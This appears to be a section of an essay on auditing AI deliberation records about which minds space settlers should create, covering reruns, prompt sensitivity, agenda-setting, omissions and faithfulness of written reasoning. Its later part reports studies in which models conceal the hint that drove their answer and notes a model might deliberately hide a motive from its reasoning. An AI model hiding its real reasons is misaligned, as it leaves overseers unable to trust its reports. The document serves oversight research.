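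Agreement is also better evidence against interference by the operator than against errors that every team and model would make. If the operator had reached its conclusion by deleting an objection or giving one side 900 copies of a model, reruns by a different team would be free of that interference and might well reach another conclusion. Agreement with the original therefore makes interference a less likely explanation for the result. But the original and the reruns may still share errors, such as overlooking the same options. Agreement doesn't show that the first record's reasoning is sound either, because a bad argument can lead to the same conclusion as a good one.

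## What disagreement among reruns shows

Reruns may also split, with some rejecting the policy of creating as many barely happy minds as possible and others accepting it. Reviewers then need to know why, because a split can come from one slanted sentence in a prompt or from a question that has no single answer.

### Separating the causes of a split

Reviewers can isolate most causes by changing one thing at a time:

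| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat a run with only the random seed changed | Repeats disagree about as often as the original runs did |
| Model differences | Give different models the same brief, documents and order | Answers vary by model, but each model's repeats agree |
| Opening brief | Give one model several briefs | Answers vary by brief |
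| Order of argument | Give one model the same material in a different order | A new order changes the answer |
| Starting values | Train copies of one model to favour different theories | Each copy ends near where it started |
| Fault or interference | Have another team repeat the run from the committed inputs | The repeats consistently reach a different answer |
| No single answer | Let each side examine the other's argument | Neither finds an error, and both keep their views |

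Reviewers first need to know how often a run disagrees with its own repeat by chance, because the other comparisons mean little without that baseline. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six AI models analyse records of government appointments in a Canadian province. They ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompt style and temperature ten times. Runs with identical settings sometimes produced different estimates, even at a temperature of zero. Much of the variation came from small choices that the instructions left open, such as how to treat missing values, and a month of moral debate leaves far more choices open.

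Reviewers can test for interference much more precisely if the operator used exact arithmetic, because a repeat with the same seeds should then match the record word for word. They have no equally direct test for whether a question lacks a single answer. They can conclude this only by ruling out the other causes of disagreement, and an undetected error would look the same.

The eight-run design, which varies seven features at once, is good at revealing a split among reruns but poor at showing which features caused it. With so few runs, the effect of each feature can't be separated from the joint effects of three pairs of other features. Once a split appears, the organisers need further reruns that change one feature at a time.

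### Twelve reruns and three opening briefs

Suppose the organisers write three opening briefs and give each one to models from four families. The first brief asks whether it would be wrong to fill new worlds with lives barely worth living. The second asks whether settlers should create as many minds as possible, even if each life is barely worth living. The third asks whether it would be wrong to deny trillions of people lives they would be glad to have. Seven of the 12 reruns endorse the original record's conclusion, which was to reject the policy:

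| Model family | First brief | Second brief | Third brief | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reject | Reject | Accept | 2 of 3 |
| B | Reject | Reject | Accept | 2 of 3 |
| C | Reject | Reject | Accept | 2 of 3 |
| D | Reject | Accept | Accept | 1 of 3 |
| Endorsements | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 7 of 12 |

The seven endorsements are spread as evenly as possible across the four families, so the choice of family explains very little. The briefs made a large difference, and every family gave opposite answers to the first and third briefs. If the endorsements had fallen at random among the 12 runs, some brief would have received none in 24 of the 792 possible arrangements, about 3 per cent. Shuffling the answers only within each family, which is a stricter test, gives 6 arrangements out of 81, about 7 per cent. The brief is the most likely cause, but 12 runs are too few to prove it.

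The reruns establish even less about the details. Taken alone, a result of none out of four is compatible with a true endorsement rate as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With only one run for each combination, nobody can tell whether family D's answer to the second brief was an accident or whether family D reads that brief differently from the others.

The total of seven out of 12 depends on which briefs the organisers happened to write, so it doesn't mean that the conclusion has a 58 per cent chance of being right. If they had replaced the second brief with another like the third, the total might have been four out of 12.

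A sensible next step would be to run one family five more times with the first brief and five more times with the third. If the brief made no difference and five of the ten runs endorsed the conclusion, the chance that all five came from the same brief would be less than 1 per cent. The organisers could then change the third brief one phrase at a time to find the words responsible.

Those words may not be a distortion. The third brief includes a point the others leave out, that people with barely happy lives might be glad to be alive. Reviewers should search the other records for this point. If it never comes up, the organisers could add it to the source documents and rerun the first brief. If the models then accept the policy, the earlier runs probably missed a relevant argument, and the original record may have missed it too.

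### Analysts who disagreed about the same data

Human experts also reach different conclusions from the same material. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts, to use the same football data to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

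In a similar study, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes. Each team tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, reports that 84 per cent of teams answered yes to one hypothesis and about 6 per cent to some others, but between 22 and 37 per cent answered yes to five of the nine.

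The commentary also attributes some of the divergence to the yes-or-no format, which could cause the same problem in reruns. If one run ends 52 per cent confident that settlers should reject the policy and another ends 48 per cent confident, a tally would count them as opposed. Each rerun should therefore report its confidence as well as its verdict.

Several research groups have now repeated these experiments with AI analysts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used the football data and two other datasets, with four models and five ways of framing the task. Runs supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, when the prompt strongly encouraged the model to look for support than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. An AI auditor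 rejected a third of the 4,946 runs for faults such as invented results, and excluding those runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Bertran and colleagues also gave AI analysts one human team's documented method and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. The resulting estimates clustered around that team's original one. Organisers could use the same approach to find the source of a disagreement. For example, they might fix the definition of welfare in every brief and see whether the reruns still disagree.

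Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced most of the disagreement on some questions to a single choice. They had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about a financial market, using the same ten years of trading data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 per cent. That choice accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in volume estimates. Choices also differed by model. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 chose another.

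The experiment also gives a reason not to settle a split by showing the reruns to one another. Written criticism from other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. When the agents then read the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80 to 99 per cent among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Among agents measuring volume, 87 per cent of those using dollars switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those using shares switched to dollars. Agreement that appears only after reruns have read each other's conclusions is therefore very weak evidence. If organisers let the two sides exchange arguments, they should hide which side is in the majority and count a changed conclusion only when the model identifies the step it now rejects.

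### Moral verdicts under rewording and reordering

All those studies concerned data analysis. Research on moral questions suggests that models' verdicts are at least as sensitive to presentation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Four models judged each post, first in its original form and then in altered versions that kept the same conflict. The researchers also varied the instructions for a smaller sample:

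| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 4 to 13%, depending on the model |
| Small edits, such as a different irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |

The small edits had no more effect than chance variation, so treating them as a cause of disagreement would be a mistake. The other changes clearly mattered. Verdicts were most likely to change on dilemmas where a model's repeated answers already varied. The four models are now old, but reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the instructions or the text varied.

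Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that models' views on moral dilemmas can depend on whether the question is phrased positively or negatively, one of the differences between the first and third briefs.

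Averaging the answers can hide this instability. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and checked whether the answers fitted a consistent ranking of principles such as loyalty and care. They used six sets of examples and presented each pair in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed the ranking, or changed how the answers failed to form one. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, and those four rankings were nearly the same. For three of the four, the average ranking matched none of the individual ones. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less stable. Even so, organisers should never publish an average of reruns without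 the separate results.

A model can also become more consistent without judging any better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet trained a small model to write better moral arguments, with the model itself as judge. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6 per cent of its verdicts on difficult dilemmas, down from 14.3 per cent. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and it sided with the narrator about as often as before. A model family that gives the same answer to all three briefs therefore isn't necessarily the one to trust.

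Human reflection is also path-dependent, meaning that its result can depend on the order in which considerations come up. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups moral scenarios in different orders. The order affected all the groups' judgements by a similar amount. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a long deliberation, this matters more than a changed verdict on one case, because a model that adopts a principle on the first day may apply it for the rest of the month. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers had participants pause and think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects of order and framing.

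More reflection therefore may not remove path dependence. To look for it, the organisers can run the same model with the same material in opposite orders, then compare the dependency maps to find the earliest load-bearing step on which the two runs disagree. (An operator could also choose the order to get a particular result, which is a separate problem.)

### Whether a split means that somebody is wrong

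In the 12 reruns, each family gave opposite answers about the same policy under the first and third briefs. If the question has one right answer, as a moral realist would hold, exactly four of those eight runs are wrong, and nobody can tell from the split which four. The split should also lower a realist's confidence in the runs that happen to be right, since a different brief would apparently have led the same models to the wrong answer.

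A realist doesn't have to assume that every moral question has one right answer. Two policies might be equally good, or the facts might not fix an exact threshold for a life worth adding. But explaining disagreement among reruns this way would excuse any careless deliberation, so it is reasonable only after a serious search for mistakes.

People who ground values in idealised attitudes can accept several endpoints more easily. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, discusses idealising subjectivism, the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. One problem he raises is that a person can be idealised in many ways, for instance by adding knowledge or time to think, and these may lead to different values. Another is that choosing between these idealisations seems to require the very values they were meant to supply. Carlsmith concludes that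 the view can't provide an authoritative standard of value without strong empirical assumptions. One such assumption would be that well-conducted reflections converge, and a persistent split among reruns is evidence against it.

A subjectivist can accept several endpoints without accepting all of them, since she has as much reason as a realist to reject runs with serious faults or slanted briefs. The two would disagree only about a split that remains after they reject those runs. The realist would still suspect a hidden error, while the subjectivist could conclude that people have to choose.

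If the decision is irreversible, such a split is a good reason not to act on either conclusion alone. Settlers could leave the larger question open and begin with modest populations in a few star systems, a first step that defenders of both views might accept.

### When to look harder at the outlier

If 11 reruns reject the policy and one accepts it, the one is more likely to be mistaken, other things being equal. But in at least three situations it deserves more attention than any of the 11.

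The clearest case for favoring an outlier over the majority is when it contains an argument that the other runs never considered. A flaw that takes months to find can take only minutes to confirm, so one run that identifies a real equivocation outweighs any number of runs that missed it. Reviewers should extract the argument and search the other records for a reply.

An outlier also matters if it lacks something that all the others share. Suppose the 11 models learned from much the same texts and the twelfth learned from a separate collection. In the extreme case, the 11 always give the same answer and count as a single source. If that source and the twelfth model are each right 80 per cent of the time, the evidence is evenly balanced despite the vote of 11 to one.

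In the third situation, the outlier ended with a different view from the one it started with. Reviewers should look in its record for what caused the change.

A crash, a corrupted document or a dishonest supervisor might also produce an outlier. Reviewers should check for these, but must check the majority just as carefully. Any record of a billion steps probably contains something that looks like a reason to throw it out. Suppose a determined search has a 60 per cent chance of finding such a defect in any record. If reviewers search only the five dissenting runs in the earlier example, they will discard three of them on average, and a vote of seven to five will become seven to two. If they search all 12, they will discard about the same proportion from each side.

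### Reporting every rerun

An operator who dislikes the results of the third brief could call it badly worded and drop it. The remaining runs would support the conclusion seven to one, and nobody would learn that the answer depends on the brief. Dropping all five dissenting runs would be worse, because the remaining seven would make the result look unanimous.

The organisers should exclude some reruns, such as one that used the wrong model or stopped halfway, but they should publish the rules for doing so before the first rerun begins. Gao and Xiao do something similar in a system for testing published research. One AI agent lists the possible ways to analyse the data, and a second agent rates each as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone calculates a result. Across ten published studies, the second agent rated 281 of 1,857 options invalid.

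Rules for excluding runs should refer only to how a run was conducted, and the people who apply them shouldn't know its conclusion. A rule that excluded any run with a "repugnant" conclusion would be unfair even if it were fixed in advance, and as bad as discarding runs afterwards because their conclusions were awkward.

Even a fair rule for excluding runs may remove more from one side. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the auditor rejected between 21 and 23 per cent of runs with neutral or mildly slanted prompts, but more than half of those prompted to seek confirmation. In a deliberation, a safety filter might stop more of the runs heading towards an unpopular conclusion, and the completed runs would then show more agreement than the full set would have.

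The organisers should publish excluded runs too, with the reason for each exclusion, and give the totals with and without them. The public list should give each run's model, brief, seed, order of material, supervising team, final root, verdict and confidence. If the organisers announced the number of reruns in advance, readers will be able to tell whether any are missing.

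## Omissions and agenda-setting that the record does not show

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised fellow political scientists who measured power by who won actual disputes, as Robert Dahl had recently done in New Haven. They pointed out that powerful people may never need to win a dispute, because they can prevent questions that threaten them from coming up and leave everyone else to argue about safe ones. E. E. Schattschneider had made a related point in 1960. Baumgartner recalls in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective* that Schattschneider considered the struggle over what to fight about the most fundamental political conflict.

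A dispute that never happened is hard to observe. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) addresses this problem by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where US Steel dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. Someone who read only the minutes of Gary's council might not have noticed that anything was missing.

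An AI deliberation can have the same kind of gap. Suppose the organisers ask which minds settlers of other star systems should create, but never ask whether the settlers should go yet. Even if the named models wrote every step, the operator published all of them, and each step followed from the ones it cites, the record would still lack an option that many people might prefer. Checks for altered or deleted text would not reveal the omission.

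### Three honest votes

An operator can also steer a deliberation that includes every option, by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose there are three options. "Many" is to create as many minds as possible, even if each life is barely worth living. "Few" is to create fewer and much happier minds, and "Wait" is to postpone settlement for 10,000 years. Three blocs, each with 300 copies of a model, rank them as follows:

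| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many | Few | Wait |
| 2 | Few | Wait | Many |
| 3 | Wait | Many | Few |

The third bloc thinks that settlement is premature, but that if it goes ahead, the greater wrong is to deny life to people who would be glad to live.

Between Many and Few, blocs 1 and 3 choose Many, so it wins by 600 to 300. Few beats Wait by the same margin, and Wait beats Many. The majority's preferences therefore go round in a circle, although each bloc's own ranking is perfectly consistent. If the operator holds one vote and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the order decides the result:

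| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many against Few | Many | Many against Wait | Wait |
| Few against Wait | Few | Few against Many | Many |
| Wait against Many | Wait | Wait against Few | Few |

To steer the outcome, the operator only has to hold its preferred option back until the last vote. This works though every copy votes honestly and the record contains the correct counts. Even if models never hold a formal vote, the same thing can happen whenever they discard the weaker of two options and continue with the stronger.

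Reviewers can detect this by asking for a vote on every pair of options. Three options need three votes and 20 options need 190, which is trivial in a record of a billion steps. If the results form a cycle, the operator should report the cycle rather than a winner.

Voting on every pair doesn't help if the operator leaves an option out. Without Wait, Many beats Few by 600 to 300, and there is no sign of a cycle. Without Many, Few wins, and without Few, Wait wins. An operator can therefore choose the winner by choosing which option to omit. An omission can change the result even when there is no cycle, as it would if all three blocs ranked Wait first and the operator left it out.

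### How far an agenda-setter can go

Real policies are rarely limited to three options. The number of minds and their level of welfare can both vary continuously, so a policy is more like a point on a map. The political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority votes between such points in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). His theorem implies that someone who controls the agenda can almost always design a series of votes that ends wherever they like. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he proved that such a series generally exists between almost any two points, under fairly weak assumptions about what the voters want.

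McKelvey notes that the path can even end at an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative. This can happen in the example if there is a fourth option, "Few at double the cost", which every bloc ranks just below Few. The operator first puts Few against Many, and Many wins. Wait then beats Many. Few at double the cost then beats Wait by 600 to 300, because blocs 1 and 2 prefer it. All 900 copies prefer Few to this result, but Few lost in the first vote.

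William Riker, another political scientist, concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that the result of a vote may depend more on the agenda than on any real popular will. He later used the word "heresthetic" for the art of arranging a choice so that one's own side wins. One of his examples is from the Roman Senate in AD 105. A consul had died in suspicious circumstances, and the senators had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute his freedmen. Pliny the Younger wanted an acquittal and insisted on a single vote with all three options, which would have split the opposition. The leader of those who favoured execution then dropped his proposal and supported banishment, which apparently won.

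Voters who foresee an agenda's effect can therefore defeat it, as Pliny discovered. In the example with three blocs, suppose the operator puts Many against Few first, then the winner against Wait. Bloc 1 can foresee that Many would lose to Wait, so it votes for Few in the first vote, and Few goes on to win. But an operator who expects this can choose a different order. When voters look ahead in this way, Wait wins if Many is kept for last, and Many wins if Few is kept for last.

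McKelvey's theorem may also exaggerate the danger. Feld, Grofman and Miller show that it is much easier to move a series of votes towards the centre of opinion than away from it, and expect plausible agendas to end near the centre. Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that nearly all the supposed cycles were mistakes. Even if a large group's rankings were completely random, no option would beat all the others only about 9 per cent of the time with three options, though about 49 per cent of the time with ten. However, a parliament would notice if its speaker called a hundred strange votes in a row, whereas a hundred extra votes in a billion steps would go unnoticed.

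### When silence gives the operator away

Operators may also know of an argument or result and withhold it. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem, in which a seller can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them. If buyers assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out, the seller does best to reveal everything.

Suppose an outside philosopher privately grades how well a record answers its strongest objection, from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely. The operator can publish the signed grade or withhold it. If readers treat silence as an average grade of 3, operators with a 4 or a 5 will publish. Silence then means a grade of 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so operators with a 3 will publish too. The average for silence falls to 1.5, and operators with a 2 have a reason to publish. In the end, only operators with a 1 withhold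 their grade, so readers can infer that a withheld grade is a 1.

This reasoning fails if readers don't know whether there is anything to hide. Suppose half of all operators never asked for a grade. Silence then has an average value of about 2.6, because many silent operators have nothing to publish, and those with a grade of 1 or 2 can hide among them. The reasoning also fails if readers draw the wrong inference from silence. In an experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not sceptical enough about information that others withheld, so those who withheld bad news benefited.

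Competition between informants can make up for some of this. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a shrewd and well-informed decision-maker may need only one interested party to get at the truth. Competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is neither, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of one of the results, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one informant wants it known.

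The three blocs meet this condition if they know about all three options. If the operator leaves out Wait, Many will win, which is the worst result for bloc 2. Bloc 2 therefore has a reason to bring up Wait, even though it is only its second choice, and bloc 3 has an even stronger reason. But suppose the organisers invite only two advocates, a totalist and a defender of the critical-level view, and each hopes to set one policy for all star systems. A fourth option, letting each settlement decide for itself, would disappoint both, so neither has a reason to mention it, however strongly they oppose each other.

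The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the full set of options or arguments. Readers can assume the worst about a missing grade because they know that grades exist and run from 1 to 5. They can't do the same for an argument they have never heard of, since they won't notice that the record omits it. Nor can they assume the worst about everything a record might have left out, because every record leaves out an unlimited number of things and they would have to reject every record. Rivalry between informants also can't make any of them reveal an argument they haven't thought of.

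### How well models notice missing text

A model may struggle to find the gaps in a record when people can't list everything that ought to be in it. AI judges have already had trouble with summaries that leave things out, and models have difficulty with even simpler omissions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software, then showed 14 models the original and shortened versions together and asked which lines were missing.

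The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71 out of 100, and the worst scored 15. No model scored more than 40 on the software changes. When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tried each scored at least 86. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. This suggests they would struggle to notice that one short exchange was missing from a vast record.

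Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism language models use to look back at relevant parts of a text. A model can attend to an added line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When the researchers marked each gap with the words "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the software changes rose from 36 to 65. Reviewers can't add such markers because they would have to know where the gaps were.

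Newer models have improved unevenly. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes two attempts to reproduce the benchmark with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored perfectly on number sequences but only 23 and 45 on software changes, partly because of false alarms. It listed an average of 26 lines as missing in one attempt and 13 in the other, when fewer than four were missing.

Reviewers don't need a language model to find deleted text. As Fu and colleagues point out, an ordinary program can compare two files and list every missing line. Their test gives the model the original to compare with, so it is useful mainly as a warning about harder cases, where there is no original.

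### Arguments that nobody wrote

Nobody has a complete list of the arguments the models should have made in a debate, so a reviewer can find a missing argument only by thinking of it, which may be as hard as doing the philosophy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied a similar problem with answer keys, which are lists of all the acceptable answers to a question. When they planted mistakes in such lists, models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can challenge an answer that is on the list, but has to produce the whole list independently to be sure that none is missing.

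The same models were much better at deciding whether a given answer belonged on the list than at writing the list. Most of these experiments didn't let the models reason before answering. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 reason first, the gap nearly disappeared for lists that followed a simple rule, such as all the words with a double letter. But when the models had to write a set of tests that would accept every correct computer program and reject the rest, reasoning helped Opus 4.8 a great deal and didn't help GPT-5.1. No simple rule generates all the good arguments about population ethics, so the test-writing task is probably the better guide to how well models would list them.

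The gap between catching omissions and catching other errors may be smaller for people than for models. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors checking AI-written messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. This is a reason for people to list the arguments a record should contain and for models to check whether each one is there.

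A model that finds nothing may also be too quick to answer "no". *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three fairly small models could tell if a missing item justified "no" or only "unknown". When a title was missing from a list of conference papers, for example, the correct answer was "no" if the list was the full index, but "unknown" if it was the top 20 results of a search. Without an explanation of this rule, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37 to 76 per cent of the cases where they should have said "unknown". Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered this to between 12 and 28 per cent. Even then, the models got most cases wrong when they had to infer from the kind of source that the list was incomplete.

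Min and colleagues also stress that a source can be complete for one question and incomplete for another. A full index of a conference's main papers doesn't show whether a workshop paper exists. Similarly, a complete deliberation record can show that no model proposed waiting 10,000 years without showing that there is no good case for waiting.

### Reasons that stay out of the written reasoning

The record can also omit the real reason for a conclusion. A model may argue for an answer that it reached for another reason, such as a slanted phrase in the prompt. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

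The best-known test is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a correct-looking answer hidden in the question's data. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

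Both models' reasoning was less faithful on the harder of the two sets of questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unfaithful explanations were longer than its faithful ones, averaging about 2,060 tokens compared with about 1,440. Training the model to get more answers right made its reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on the easier questions and 20 per cent on the harder ones.

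With a disclosure rate of 25 per cent, silence about an influence is weak evidence that there was none. A reviewer who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a slanted brief produced a conclusion should lower that only to 43 per cent if the reasoning never mentions the slant. If each step had an independent 25 per cent chance of revealing the influence, 20 steps would reveal it 99.7 per cent of the time. But a model that omits an influence from one step may well omit it from the next 19 for the same reason.

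Those experiments used artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports each answer with a different line of argument. Models that reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely. Reviewers could borrow this test by asking the deliberating models whether totalism is more plausible than the critical-level view and, separately, whether the reverse is true. A model that argues for "no" both times may think the two are equally plausible, but if its reasoning doesn't mention that, something else probably explains its answers.

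*Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes faithfulness as dependent on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on exam questions may not carry over to moral philosophy. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how much an observer can learn from the reasoning. A model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves out an important factor. A model might also deliberately keep a motive out of its reasoning, and reading the record might not reveal it.

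A hidden cause doesn't make an argument unsound, but it can matter. If the models argued for a critical level because their training had led them to find barely happy lives repugnant, that reaction would be an important consideration that nobody had examined. Reruns with a reworded brief can reveal an influence that left no trace in the text, much as Crenson's comparison of the two cities did, but someone has to suspect the influence first.

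### Lists of expected considerations

Before the deliberation starts, people with opposed views can list the options and arguments that a good record ought to contain, so that reviewers have specific items to look for. The lists must stay secret until the deliberation ends, or the operator could have the models mention each item without discussing it. The people who wrote the lists can publish a commitment to each one beforehand.

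Suppose a team of totalists lists 80 considerations and a team of critical-level defenders lists 70, with 40 on both lists, for a total of 110. The operator should have to show where the record deals with each one, since the reviewers can't search the whole record. If reviewers need 20 minutes to judge the passages for each item, the whole list takes about 37 hours.

Reviewers should judge how well the record treats each argument as well as whether it appears. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compares models' answers in Bengali and English, recording whether each piece of required information is missing, wrong or insufficient. A count of missing items revealed no difference between the languages, but two of the three models covered the required content less well in Bengali. Similarly, a record could dismiss the case for waiting in one sentence and still pass a test that checked only for omissions.

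Perhaps the record contains proper answers to 90 of the 110 considerations, mentions 12 too briefly and omits eight. Reviewers would have to decide whether the eight matter. If five are minor variations on arguments already answered in the record, the operator could ask the models to consider the other three and extend the record.

The overlap calculation used for two dependency maps gives a total of about 140 considerations here, so about 30 would be on neither list. If the record omitted those at the same rate, it would lack about two of them. Both figures are probably too low, because the teams share blind spots and the arguments neither thought of are likely to be obscure. A third team from another philosophical tradition, or one with no philosophers, would help more than a longer list from either of the first two.

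### Letting others set the agenda

Each side could also write its own agenda, with its own question, options and order of discussion, and the organisers could run the deliberation once with each agenda. With the three blocs, each side would keep its favourite option until last, and each run would have a different winner. Readers would learn that the agenda had decided the original result. If Few won all three runs, they could be fairly confident that the order of the votes hadn't decided it. But rival agenda-setters can still share an interest in leaving something out, such as the option of letting each settlement decide for itself. At least one agenda-setter should therefore have no stake in settlement, and could perhaps be chosen by lottery.

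Outside submissions can come from people whom the organisers would never think to invite. The operator could accept proposed options and arguments for a year before the deliberation and give each sender a signed receipt. There might be 100,000 submissions, many nearly identical, so somebody would have to group them and decide which ones the models should discuss. That person would have the power to keep issues off the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz described. To limit this power, the operator should publish every rejected submission with the reason and let any of the rival teams restore one.

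The minds that the settlers might create have more at stake than anyone, but they can't submit anything to the deliberation, and people or models can only guess what they would say. The organisers could appoint advocates for them, but the advocates would disagree about whether someone who might never exist has an interest in existing, which is part of what the deliberation is supposed to decide.

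Reruns can also test whether the order in which the models discuss the questions affects their conclusion. Six questions have 720 possible orders, too many to try, but six reruns are enough to put each question in each position once. If the conclusion is the same every time, order probably matters little. If it changes only when the question about waiting comes first, that question's position may be the cause. Reviewers would still need to compare the arguments in those runs, because six orders can't separate the effect of a question's position from the effect of whatever came just before it.

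Changing the order cannot add a question that is missing from every run. The operator should therefore state the conclusion as a comparison, such as "Of the seven options discussed, the models preferred Few", and list all seven beside it. A reader who knows of an eighth will then see that the models did not discuss it.
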